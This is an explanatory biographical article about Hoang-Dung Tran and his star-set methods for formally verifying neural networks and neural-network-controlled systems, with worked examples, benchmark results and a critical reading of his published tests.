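# Hoang-Dung Tran: career and work on the formal verification of neural networks

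## Who is Hoang-Dung Tran, and what is he trying to prove about AI systems?

Hoang-Dung Tran is a computer scientist and assistant professor at the University of Florida. He develops methods for proving what neural networks, and the machines they control, can and cannot do. He earned his doctorate in 2020 at Vanderbilt University with Taylor T. Johnson, who runs a laboratory there for verifying autonomous systems. Tran is best known for his work with the star set, a geometric description of infinitely many possible inputs or outputs at once, and for two software tools that use it, NNV and StarV.

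A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that a computer has adjusted to fit examples, rather than from rules someone wrote. Such a network can be very accurate and still change its answer when its input changes by an amount no person would notice. Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020) give this as a reason why testing is not enough where safety is at stake, in their survey *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*. For example, a small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit may have 28 by 28 pixels, or 784. If each pixel can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are 3^784 versions of the picture, about 10^374. A tester can try a few million of them and may miss a harmful one.

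### What a proof about a network looks like

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement for every allowed input, instead of testing samples. The approach Tran uses is based on the reachable set, which contains every output the network can produce from the allowed inputs. Let F be the function that the network computes, X the set of allowed inputs (say, every picture within one shade of a given picture) and U the set of outputs that the requirement forbids (every output that gives the wrong label). The reachable set is then Y = F(X). If Y and U do not overlap, the requirement holds for every input in X. If they do, some allowed input produces a forbidden output.

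Computing Y exactly can take a great deal of computation. Each artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through an activation function, very often the ReLU, max(0, x), which returns zero for a negative number and leaves any other number unchanged. An exact method has to follow both cases wherever both can occur, so the number of combinations can double with each neuron, and 20 neurons can give about a million. Tran and Xiang report that in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons. They also note that checking even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. One of the earliest approaches they describe could handle at most 20 hidden neurons, the ones between input and output.

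It takes less computation to find an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains all of Y and possibly more. If this larger set misses U, then so does Y, and the proof holds. If it overlaps U, the overlap may consist only of points that the network can never produce, so the method has to return "unknown". These extra points can appear when a method ignores how neurons depend on each other. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons that both compute max(0, x), and an output that subtracts the second neuron from the first. The output is always 0. A method that records only the range of each neuron, 0 to 1, loses the fact that the two are always equal and concludes that the output lies between −1 and 1. It therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5. Much of Tran's research is about tracking this kind of dependence without requiring too much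 computation.

A verification method is sound if it never labels an unsafe system safe, and complete if, given enough time and memory, it always determines whether the system is safe instead of returning "unknown". The range method in the toy case is sound but not complete. Soundness is essential for safety work because a "safe" result from an unsound method is no stronger evidence than a passed test.

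Other methods can also produce such proofs. One family, described in the survey, turns the network into an optimisation problem with a switch δ, equal to 0 or 1, for each ReLU. If z is the neuron's weighted sum plus its constant, x is its output and M is a very large number, the inequalities x ≥ z, x ≤ z + Mδ, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ M(1 − δ) force x = z when δ is 0 and x = 0 when δ is 1. A solver then looks for a setting of the switches that breaks the requirement. Another family adapts logic solvers. Reluplex, an early example, splits each ReLU into a pair of variables and corrects pairs whose values don't match the ReLU function. Its test case, a set of small networks that give collision-avoidance advice to unmanned aircraft, became a standard benchmark called ACAS Xu. These methods check one requirement at a time. A reachable set takes more work to build, but an engineer can plot it, check several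 requirements against it, or use it as the starting point of a further computation.

That last use matters for cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines or processes controlled by software, such as cars and aircraft. When a network is the controller, the requirement usually concerns the machine's behavior, for example that a car must keep a safe distance from the one ahead. The network's output changes the car's speed, and the new speed and distance become the network's next input. The proof has to cover this loop for as many steps as the requirement does, and any surplus in the set at one step carries over into the next.

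### From control theory to neural networks

Tran came to the subject from control theory. His University of Florida faculty page lists no degree before the doctorate. His earliest publication in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, is a 2014 conference paper on networked control systems, written with Quang Phuc Ha and Quang-Vinh Dang. Johnson's curriculum vitae lists Tran as his doctoral student from spring 2015 to summer 2020, though the two had already published a journal article on an inverter for solar power in December 2014. The doctorate began while Johnson was teaching at the University of Texas at Arlington, which he left for Vanderbilt in August 2016.

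Tran's first papers in Johnson's group dealt with large linear systems, differential equations and groups of machines that have to coordinate, rather than neural networks. Johnson still lists the dissertation topic as distributed cyber-physical systems. Tran's first recorded work on neural networks is a 2017 preprint with Weiming Xiang and Johnson on estimating what a multilayer network can output, and by 2019 neural networks were Tran's main subject.

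The thesis, Tran's *Verification of Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), dates from August of that year. It sets out a framework of reachability algorithms for inputs or starting conditions that are uncertain within known bounds, and it applies the framework to four subjects:

- feed-forward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output;
- control systems with a network as the controller;
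- convolutional networks that classify images;
- semantic segmentation networks, which give a label to every pixel of an image.

Tran and his co-workers put the algorithms into NNV, a verification toolbox written mostly in MATLAB.

The thesis won two prizes. Vanderbilt University's *Tran receives IEEE cyber-physical systems dissertation award* (2021) reports that the cyber-physical systems committee of IEEE, an engineering society, chose it as an outstanding dissertation for "the application of star sets in the scalable verification of neural networks". In January 2025 it won the gold prize in the first SIU Prize in Computer Science, which Saigon International University gives to doctorate holders who are Vietnamese or of Vietnamese origin. Tuoi Tre News' *Scientist from US university wins computer science award in Vietnam* (2025) reports that the prize was worth 2 billion dong, about $79,000.

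Citations are another, rougher sign of how the work has been received. In an early 2025 statement supporting his own promotion, Johnson wrote that three of his group's papers were among the six most cited of the previous five years at Computer Aided Verification (CAV), a leading conference in the field, and that another was the most cited at the International Symposium on Formal Methods. Tran is an author of all four. Johnson had an interest in presenting the papers favorably, and citations measure attention, not whether the methods work on networks of practical size.

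By June 2021 Tran was an assistant professor at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, where he stayed for about four years. He moved to Florida in 2025, most likely in spring or summer. Tuoi Tre News still placed him at Nebraska on 12 January. Xiang's March slides, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* (2025), name Nebraska as the lead on their joint grant, but that may only show which university held the money. *StarV*, a paper by Tran, Choi and colleagues for that summer's CAV conference, gives Florida as his address. He also appears as Dung Tran at Florida, Dung Hoang Tran at Nebraska and, in Vietnamese order, Tran Hoang Dung.

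### Collaborators and group

Johnson and Tran have published together on nearly every topic Tran has worked on. They continued to collaborate after Tran's doctorate, and in 2023 they produced a second version of NNV and a conference tutorial on verification. Johnson also co-founded the field's annual competition for neural network verifiers and a related contest for systems controlled by neural networks. Tran co-wrote the reports on the second contest in 2019 and 2020.

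Weiming Xiang was a postdoctoral researcher in Johnson's laboratory from 2015 to 2019 and now works at Augusta University. He and Tran started with switched systems, which jump between several sets of dynamics, and then wrote the group's first papers on neural networks. Their early method runs the network on a finite set of inputs and bounds how far the output can move when each input varies within a small cell around it. Together, the bounded regions contain every possible output. The method also works with activation functions other than the ReLU, but Tran and Xiang acknowledge that the error builds up from layer to layer and that reducing it takes more simulations, and therefore more computation. Soon after, Tran began to work mainly on star sets.

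Stanley Bak, who had worked with Johnson at the Air Force Research Laboratory, brought experience with very large linear systems. In 2019, he, Tran and Johnson published a method for systems with up to a billion dimensions. Bak then worked with Tran on faster exact analysis of ReLU networks and on image networks. In 2022, Bak and Tran, without other co-authors, reported that the neural network compression of an early ACAS Xu prototype is unsafe.

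Diego Manzanas Lopez and Luan Viet Nguyen were doctoral students with Tran. Manzanas Lopez worked with him on control systems, including a case study of an unmanned underwater vehicle, and is the first author of the paper on NNV's second version. Nguyen, now at the University of Dayton, worked with Tran on linear systems, on checking the safety of groups of machines as they run, and later on binary neural networks.

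The link with Toyota dates to at least 2021, when Bardh Hoxha co-wrote a paper with Tran and Johnson's group on the geometry of ReLU networks. Hoxha, a researcher at Toyota's North American research and development arm, has since worked with Tran on repairing faulty networks and on recurrent networks, which process sequences. His colleague Georgios Fainekos joined in 2023 for the work on probabilities, in which a proof gives the chance of a failure, not just a yes or no. Both co-authored StarV.

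Tran's group has a website under the name V2A2. The group's most visible members are Sung Woo Choi, Yuntao Li and Qing Liu, who all list Florida as their address in *StarV*. Choi has published with Tran since 2023, and Choi, Li and Tran share equal credit for the StarV tool.

### Who pays for the work

The University of Florida's *Dung Tran* lists titles for five current grants. Most of the money comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

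| Grant | Funder | Term at Florida |
|---|---|---|
| CAREER: Enabling Trustworthy Complex Learning-enabled Autonomy | NSF | April 2026 to January 2030 |
| SLES: Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems | NSF, with Open Philanthropy | January 2026 to July 2027 |
| FMitF: StarV, a verification tool | NSF | January 2026 to September 2027 |
| Causal Reinforcement Learning for Smart Building CPS | NSF | November 2025 to August 2028 |
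| Research agreement | Toyota | January to December 2026 |

In 2025, while at Nebraska, Tran won a CAREER award (number 2441334), which the NSF gives to promising junior faculty. The part that moved with him to Florida is worth $341,006. An earlier grant came from Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF), a programme that helps turn verification research into usable tools. It began in October 2022 and paid Tran and Johnson to prepare NNV for industrial use; Johnson's half was $100,000. Tuoi Tre News reported that by January 2025 Tran had taken part in projects worth about $2.6 million and had led projects worth about $1.92 million of that total.

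In November 2023 Nebraska announced a new NSF grant of $529,041 to Tran without naming the award. It was most probably for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), award 2331937, which Tran leads in collaboration with Xiang at Augusta. The University of Florida lists an untitled NSF grant to Tran that began on 1 December 2023. His earlier NSF grants had started months before the announcement, and his CAREER award came more than a year after it.

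NSF lists the Nebraska–Augusta project among 11 that shared $10.9 million from a programme it describes as a partnership with two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for the programme and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

### His public case for verification

Tran makes his fullest argument for a general reader in the abstract of his NSF CAREER project. He argues that engineers should prove neural networks safe and robust before putting them into machines such as cars, because networks can react unexpectedly to tiny changes in their input. He cites accidents with Tesla and Uber vehicles to illustrate the stakes. According to the abstract, existing methods are strong on single networks and single controllers, but an autonomous car contains several learning components that act on one another and on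 the road over time, and tools to verify the whole system are lacking. Tran proposes to model such a system as a graph, with components as nodes and their interactions as edges. He would then track how the reachable set of one component depends on that of another, and compute how likely the system is to meet requirements that involve time. He plans to test the results in simulators and on small self-driving cars.

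The gap he identifies is real, but his argument from the accidents to the remedy is weaker. The abstract does not analyse the crashes, so it does not show whether a proof about the networks would have prevented any of them. A proof covers only the inputs and the requirement that someone wrote down, so it gives no protection in situations the engineers left out.

The SLES project adds a reason to want numerical answers as well as yes-or-no ones, which don't distinguish a failure that occurs once in ten million trips from one that occurs every day. NSF's abstract for the project presents the two kinds of answer as complementary. Tran warned a general audience in University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tran's verification tool to make autonomous vehicles safer and smarter* (2023) that deep learning models "could lead your system into a scenario that you don't want", and said that analysing such a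 system takes a very complex mathematical and computational framework.

The survey with Xiang and Johnson looks at an earlier stage, when engineers train the networks. Selma Saidi of TU Dortmund, who introduced the survey in *IEEE Design & Test*, describes the three as advocates of building verification into training to make networks more robust. This approach is appealing because checking only the finished network can give engineers grounds to reject it but can't improve it.

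The University of Florida lists AI safety as one of his research areas, but the dangers discussed in the Nebraska interview and the two project abstracts are accidents with vehicles and robots. Neither AI regulation nor catastrophic risk from advanced AI comes up in them.

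## How does the star-set method check a neural network?

A short list of numbers describes a star set, and a program can pass the set through a network layer by layer. Researchers developed star sets for linear systems, whose later states depend proportionally on their starting states. Tran and his co-authors adapted them to neural networks in 2019.

### Origins in linear systems

Simulating a machine from one starting state usually shows what happens from that state only. In a linear system, a few simulations are enough to work out what happens from other starting states too. Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016), in *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems*, did this with the superposition principle. If shifting the starting state by some amount shifts the later state by v, then half that shift at the start shifts the later state by half of v, and the effects of several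 shifts add up. A system with n variables therefore needs only n + 1 simulations, one from a central state and one for each direction of change.

Their example is a car with a constant acceleration of 2 units, whose position and speed each start between 2 and 4. If it starts at the centre of these ranges, with position 3 and speed 3, it reaches position 13 and speed 7 after 2 units of time. Starting one unit further along adds 1 to the final position. Starting one unit faster adds 1 to the final speed and 2 to the final position. Every state the car can be in then has the form (13, 7) + α₁(1, 0) + α₂(2, 1), with α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1. The limits on α₁ and α₂ are the same as at the start, and only the centre and the second vector have changed.

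Duggirala and Viswanathan named this description a generalized star set. Bak and Duggirala (2017), in *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, gave it the form that Tran later used, with any number of vectors and only linear inequalities on the weights. Because the inequalities are linear, they could check a star with linear programming. This standard technique finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear inequalities, or shows that no point satisfies them all. They analysed systems with up to 10,914 variables, about a hundred times as many as existing tools could handle.

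Tran's own work extended verification to larger linear systems. The direct approach needs a matrix that links every variable's starting value to every variable's later value, and for a million variables that matrix takes about 8 terabytes. Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, computed only what was needed to link the few directions in which the starting state can vary to the few quantities in the safety requirement. Reaching a billion variables depends on those directions and quantities being few, and on each variable directly affecting only a few others. The method does not bound the rounding errors of ordinary computer arithmetic, so its guarantee is weaker than a strict proof.

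### What a star is and why it is cheap to use

A star consists of a centre c, basis vectors v₁ to vₘ, and a list of linear inequalities Cα ≤ d on the weights α₁ to αₘ. It contains all the points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with Cα ≤ d.

Any bounded polyhedron, meaning a region with flat sides and no dents, can be written as a star set. Its centre is zero, its vectors are the coordinate axes, and its constraints are the polyhedron's own inequalities.

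Checking a ReLU network takes two operations on such a set. The first is an affine map, x → Wx + b, which every layer performs when it takes weighted sums and adds constants. Substituting the formula for x gives a new star with centre Wc + b, vectors Wv₁ to Wvₘ and the same inequalities. The second is a half-space cut, which keeps only the points on one side of a flat boundary, Hx ≤ g. If V is the matrix with the basis vectors as columns, the same substitution turns this condition into HVα ≤ g − Hc. The cut adds this inequality to the star and leaves the centre and vectors unchanged.

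With ordinary polyhedra, at least one of these operations is slow. A program can store a polyhedron as inequalities on x, which makes cuts easy, or as a list of corners, which makes affine maps easy, but switching between the two forms can be very slow. For a picture of 784 pixels, each with its own permitted range, the input region has 1,568 inequalities but 2^784 corners. Tran's group had tried polyhedra first, and Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, attribute that method's poor scaling to these conversions and to slow affine maps. A star needs no conversion, but its description does not directly give the largest and smallest values of a coordinate, and finding each one exactly requires solving a linear program.

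### The exact method

A neural network is not linear, because the ReLU bends at zero. It is linear on either side of the bend, though, and Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, built their exact algorithm on that fact. For every star that enters a layer, the algorithm does the following:

1. It applies the layer's weights and constants to the star.
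2. It finds the lowest value l and the highest value u that each neuron's input can take.
3. Where l is at least 0, it leaves that neuron's coordinate unchanged. Where u is at most 0, it sets the coordinate to zero.
4. Where the input can have either sign, it cuts the star in two at zero. It keeps the non-negative part as it is and sets the coordinate to zero in the negative part.

Setting a coordinate to zero is an affine map, so every step turns stars into stars. After the last layer, the union of all the stars is exactly the reachable set. The algorithm then adds the inequalities of the forbidden region to each star and uses a linear program to check whether any point is left. If every star is empty, the network meets the requirement.

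Each cut can double the number of stars, so a network with N neurons can produce up to 2^N of them. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10^90, far more than any computer could process. In practice the number is much smaller, because many neurons keep the same sign over the whole input region and many combinations of signs cannot occur. In one test on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, Tran and colleagues list counts, apparently of stars, ranging from 88 to 70,631 per network. Each star also stays manageable, since it gains at most one inequality per neuron and no new weights.

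The exact method rules out impossible combinations of neuron states, as the previous section's toy network with two identical neurons that cancel out shows. Both neurons have the same input x, so they are either both active or both at zero. Only two of the four sign combinations contain more than a single point, and the output is 0 in all four. The exact method therefore correctly gives 0, where the range method gave −1 to 1.

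### A worked example with a violation

Consider a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and output ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). The requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

The input star has its centre at (0, 0), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the inequalities −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. Here α₁ is simply x₁ and α₂ is x₂. Both neurons can have inputs of either sign, so the algorithm cuts twice and produces four stars:

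| Signs of the inputs | Output | Range of the output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | α₁ + α₂ | 0 to 2 |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ < 0 | α₁ | 0 to 1 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | α₂ | 0 to 1 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the star with two non-negative inputs contains outputs above 1.5. Adding the condition α₁ + α₂ > 1.5 to its inequalities leaves a triangle of weights with corners (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1). Because the weights still refer to the original inputs, this triangle, excluding the edge where the output is exactly 1.5, contains every input that breaks the requirement. It covers one thirty-second of the input square.

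This tracing back works for larger networks too, because the exact algorithm never adds or renames weights. To recover the bad inputs, it combines the inequalities of each output star that enters the forbidden region with the centre and vectors of the input star. Tran and colleagues demonstrated this on an ACAS Xu network with a rule they expected it to break. Of the 421 stars in the reachable set, 60 entered the forbidden region. Once the program had the reachable set, it assembled the complete set of bad inputs in about one second. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that random simulation often finds a single bad input quickly, but it cannot show where the bad inputs end. They suggest retraining the network on examples from the full set.

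### One star instead of many

The approximate method avoids the growth in numbers by never cutting. Where a neuron's input x can have either sign, the method replaces the bent ReLU line with a triangle that contains it. The neuron's output y then only has to satisfy three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The sloping upper side joins the two ends of the ReLU line, (l, 0) and (u, u). It rises by u over a distance of u − l, which gives the third inequality.

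To put the triangle into the star, the method adds a new weight αₘ₊₁ to stand for y. The neuron's input is x = cᵢ + Vᵢα, where cᵢ is the neuron's entry in the centre and Vᵢ is its row in the matrix of vectors. Substituting this into the third inequality and moving the weights to the left gives

αₘ₊₁ − (u/(u − l))Vᵢα ≤ u(cᵢ − l)/(u − l).

The paper's listing of the algorithm has a different right-hand side, ul(1 − cᵢ)/(u − l), which is wrong. With l = −1, u = 1 and cᵢ = 0, it equals −1/2 instead of the correct 1/2. No point can then satisfy all three inequalities, so the star would be empty and the check would report any network as safe. The paper's main text gives the correct triangle. In the published tests the method often returned "unknown", which suggests that the error is only in the printed listing.

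Each uncertain neuron adds one weight and three inequalities. For an ACAS Xu network with five inputs in fixed ranges, the final star has at most 305 weights and 910 inequalities, which a linear programming solver can easily handle. Most of the computation goes into repeatedly finding l and u. *NNV* describes a shortcut that first estimates these limits from the ranges of the weights alone, so fewer linear programs are needed. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) still uses the approximate step, with two linear programs per neuron, for networks that process graphs.

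In the worked example, the single star gives an output range from 0 to 2. This overlaps the forbidden values above 1.5, so the result from the star alone is "unknown". NNV then tries random inputs, and a thousand of them would almost certainly include at least one from the bad triangle.

The triangle makes the result for the cancelling network less precise. At x = 0 both neurons output 0, but the triangle includes every value from 0 to 0.5 for each of them. The approximate star therefore gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for the difference, which is actually 0. That range is still half as wide as the one calculated from separate ranges, because both neurons share the same x.

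DeepZ and DeepPoly, two rival methods from the same period, approximate the ReLU differently. DeepZ uses zonotopes, which are stars whose weights each vary independently between −1 and 1. A program can easily compute the limits of a zonotope's coordinates without linear programming, but DeepZ has to enclose the ReLU's graph in a parallelogram. DeepPoly keeps only one lower and one upper bound for each neuron, so it has to drop either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x. When l = −1 and u = 1, each method's region has twice the area of the star's triangle.

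The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU line between l and u, so any further gain in precision has to come from tighter limits or from considering several neurons together. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) pursue both in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, using a different framework based on quadratic inequalities.

### The test on collision-avoidance networks

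The main test in the 2019 paper used the ACAS Xu networks, which replace a large lookup table. Each of the 45 networks has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The five inputs are the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the lowest score determines the advice. Each network covers a different combination of previous advice and time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

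Tran and colleagues describe the three requirements in an appendix to an earlier version of the paper. In one, the "clear of conflict" score must stay at or below 1,500 when the intruder is distant and much slower. In the other two, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and either approaching or moving away more slowly than the aircraft itself. The test covered 17 pairs of a network and a requirement, and the network met the requirement in every pair.

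| Method | Proved, out of 17 | Cores | Time per case, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 17 | 1 | 42 to 5,986 |
| Exact star | 17 | 90 | 6 to 1,481 |
| Approximate star | 14 | 1 | 5.5 to 13.8 |
| Abstract domain (as in DeepPoly) | 6 | 1 | 5.3 to 6.4 |
| Zonotope (as in DeepZ) | 5 | 1 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

The exact star method was 18.9 times faster than Reluplex on average, but much of that advantage came from running on many processor cores at once. Stars are independent of each other, so the method can process them in parallel, whereas Reluplex did not use parallel computing. In the one case that the group also timed on a single core, the exact method took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653. The exact method took 80 seconds with ten cores and 31 seconds with 90. The average also gives every case equal weight. Over all 17 cases, Reluplex took 15,194 seconds and the exact method took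 1,970, a ratio of less than eight, because the speedup was smallest in the longest case.

The approximate star's results are more persuasive. On a single core, it was about 118 times faster than Reluplex on average, and it proved more than twice as many cases as either rival approximation. It took roughly as long as the abstract domain and far longer than the zonotope. However, Tran's group had reimplemented both rivals in its own tool, partly to plot their reachable sets. The comparison is therefore good evidence of how tight the three approximations are, but not of how fast the original DeepZ and DeepPoly programs run.

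A later test on more equal hardware showed that by 2020 the exact star was slower than at least one competitor on the field's standard benchmark. For *NNV*, Tran's group ran all 45 networks on a four-core desktop computer. On the requirement about an approaching intruder, the exact star settled every network, with 42 safe and 3 unsafe, in 1,371 seconds total. Reluplex took 28,454 seconds. ReluVal, a verifier from Columbia University that works with symbolic ranges, also settled every network and took 416 seconds. On the requirement about an intruder moving away, ReluVal took 27 seconds and the exact star took 470.

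On the approaching-intruder requirement, the approximate star method took 52 seconds and verified 29 of the 42 safe networks, while the zonotope method verified 2. The figure for the abstract-domain method is unreliable because the preprint gives 19 in its text and 10 in its summary table.

### The test on handwritten digits

Networks that classify images have many more inputs. Tran and colleagues trained five networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested each method on one picture of the digit 1. They looked for the largest change δ, applied to every pixel at once, for which the method could still prove that the network's answer stays the same, so a larger δ is a stronger result.

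| Hidden layers | Neurons | Zonotope | Abstract domain | Approximate star | Exact star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 | at least 0.0058 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.0087 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 | timeout |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 | timeout |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | timeout |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | timeout |

The approximate star proved the largest bounds on the three networks with more than one hidden layer, but they were only 4 to 6 percent larger than those of the abstract domain. All three approximations tied on the single-layer networks. The proven changes are also small. If the pixel scale runs from 0 to 1, one shade of grey out of 255 is about 0.004, so the best result covers a change of two or three shades and the weakest covers less than one. A single picture is also weak evidence of how the methods compare on other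 digits.

The exact method got a result only for the smallest network, where it proved a δ about a fifth larger than the approximate star could. Beyond a δ of 0.0058, it produced so many stars that the computer ran out of memory. On the other four networks, it reached the one-hour limit. Despite faster computers and later improvements, *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses NNV, still describes the exact star as often infeasible for very large networks or inputs with many dimensions.

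## How was the method extended to images and control systems?

A network that controls a machine runs repeatedly, and each command changes the network's next input. Tran and his co-workers extended star sets to these control loops in 2019 and to networks that classify full-size photographs in 2020.

### From one network to a closed loop

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, describe the machine by the equation

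xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ.

Here xₖ is the machine's state at step k, such as its distance and speed, uₖ is the network's command, and the matrices A and B determine the next state. Verification starts from a set of possible states. The network turns that set into a set of possible commands, the equation combines the two sets into the next set of states, and that set goes back into the network.

Errors build up mainly when the set of possible states is combined with the set of possible commands. A method that stores the two sets separately has to pair every state with every command, including commands the network would give only in other states. Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, the controller always gives the command −x, and the next state is x plus the command. The true next state is always 0. With separate sets, x and the command each range from −1 to 1, so the method calculates that their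 sum lies between −2 and 2. The calculated range doubles at every step, reaching −1,024 to 1,024 after ten steps.

Stars keep the pairing. Each command star has the same weights α as the state star it came from, plus the inequalities that the network's ReLUs added. If the state is c + Vα and the command is c′ + V′α, the next state is

(Ac + Bc′) + (AV + BV′)α,

under the command star's inequalities. In the example, the state is α and the command is −α, so the sum is exactly 0.

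The exact version keeps every star, and the number of stars can grow at each step. After each step, the approximate version replaces all the stars with the smallest box that contains them, which records only a range for each state variable. This version loses the connection between distance and speed from one step to the next, but it still pairs states with commands within each step.

### The emergency brake

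The main test case was a car that has to stop behind a stationary vehicle. Tran and colleagues trained the controller in the driving simulator CARLA by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and is adjusted to raise a score. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the controller lost points for collisions and for stopping too far away. It takes distance and speed as inputs, has hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons, and outputs a braking force. A second network, with 80 neurons, converts the force and the speed into an acceleration. The safety requirement is that the time to a collision always exceeds the time the car needs to stop under full braking, about v/12.5 seconds at a speed of v metres per second.

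The second network is hard for older methods because its two inputs depend on each other. With polyhedra or simple ranges, the computed sets became too wide to be useful after two steps. The approximate star stayed almost identical to the exact result for 45 steps and very close to it for five more. Computing these 50 steps, or 3.3 seconds of driving, took 831 seconds with the exact method and 104 seconds with the approximate one.

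Tran and colleagues proved that a car starting 97 to 97.5 metres from the obstacle at 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second meets the requirement for 60 steps, or 4 seconds. In a simulated run from almost the same start, the car stopped after 8.5 seconds, 1.9 metres short of the obstacle. The proof therefore covers less than half of the manoeuvre and leaves out the last metres, where the margin is smallest.

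The group also searched for the highest starting speed it could prove safe over 50 steps:

| Starting distance (m) | Highest proven speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 10–20 | 4 |
| 30–40 | 8 |
| 50–60 | 15 |
| 70–80 | 21 |
| 90–100 | 26 |

These speeds are cautious. By the paper's formula, a car braking fully from speed v travels v²/25 metres, so it could stop within 50 metres from about 35 metres per second, more than twice the proven speed. The search stopped at the first uncertain result, so it did not show that higher speeds are dangerous. The proofs assume that the car measures its distance correctly and that the linear model matches the car. The group checked the model against CARLA but not a real vehicle.

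### Cruise control and the model of the car

When a machine's equations are nonlinear, NNV uses a method from CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich. The method divides the time between two commands into short intervals, replaces the equations in each interval with linear ones, and enlarges the set of reachable states to cover the error, so the result is always an over-approximation.

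In the 2019 paper, the group tested this on four cruise controllers, each with 20 neurons per layer. When the car ahead brakes, the controller has to keep a safe gap for 5 seconds. The group divided the possible positions of the car ahead into ten ranges. It proved the five-layer controller safe in all ten, but the ten-layer one in only five, at 29 to 64 minutes per range. Random simulation found no failure in the unproven ranges, so the proofs may have failed because of the surplus in the computed sets.

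In the 2020 paper on NNV, Tran and colleagues used a five-layer controller and harder braking by the car ahead. The required gap was 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. They compared a linear model of the cars with one that added a small friction term:

| Speed of the car ahead (m/s) | Linear model | Model with friction |
|---|---|---|
| 27–30 (three ranges) | safe | unsafe |
| 24–27 (three ranges) | unsafe | unsafe |

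The six linear cases took 84 seconds in total, and the cases with friction took about 23 times as long. An "unsafe" result is conclusive here, because NNV reports it only after a simulation has violated the requirement.

Tran and colleagues call the failures with friction surprising and attribute them to training on the linear model. They warn that real cars will always differ from the model used in training. The warning is sound, but the explanation is incomplete because they do not trace how the failures arise. Friction that grows with speed slows the faster car more. Here the faster car is the one behind, so the direct effect of friction should be to widen the gap.

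### ImageStar

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), Tran, Bak and colleagues kept the star's formula but made the centre and each basis vector an image. For example, a picture in which one pixel may vary can be represented with only two images, the original and one that is zero everywhere except at that pixel.

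ImageStars suit convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, over an image and compute a weighted sum at each position. This computation is an affine map, so the program treats an ImageStar like any other star and applies the filter to each of its images separately. Average pooling, which replaces each small block of pixels with its mean, works the same way, and neither step introduces any error.

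Max pooling keeps the largest value in each block, and which pixel is largest can depend on the weights. In the paper's example, a block contains the values 4 + α, 3, 2 and 0, with α between −2 and 2. The maximum is 4 + α when α is at least −1, and 3 otherwise. The exact method splits the star at α = −1. The approximate method keeps one star and adds a weight β for the maximum, with β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6.

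On three networks for handwritten digits, the group compared the approximate ImageStar with its own versions of the DeepZ and DeepPoly methods. The test allowed the brightest pixels, about 25 per picture on average in the hardest setting, to turn almost black. In that setting, ImageStar proved the medium network robust on 88 of 100 pictures, compared with 38 for DeepPoly and none for DeepZ. DeepPoly ran out of memory on the large network. On colour pictures, ImageStar did only slightly better than the original DeepZ program, which was faster when many pixels could change.

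### What the VGG results cover

In the paper, the group tested its method on VGG16 and VGG19, two well-known photo classifiers with more than 100 million parameters each. It took 20 pictures of bell peppers and used DeepFool, an attack program, to find a small change to each picture that made the network give a wrong label. It then tried to prove that the network would still recognise a pepper after any fraction of that change between l and l + δ. With l between 96 and 98 percent, it succeeded for 85 percent of the pictures on VGG16 and for 95 to 100 percent on VGG19. The DeepPoly method succeeded for the same percentages.

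| One pepper picture, l from 50 to 99 percent | Exact (seconds) | Approximate (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 64 to 68 | 59 to 61 |
| VGG19 | 67 to 1,770 | 63 to 201 |

For this picture, VGG19 failed once l reached 98 percent. The exact method proved the failure and produced a picture that the network labelled a strawberry, while the approximate method returned "unknown".

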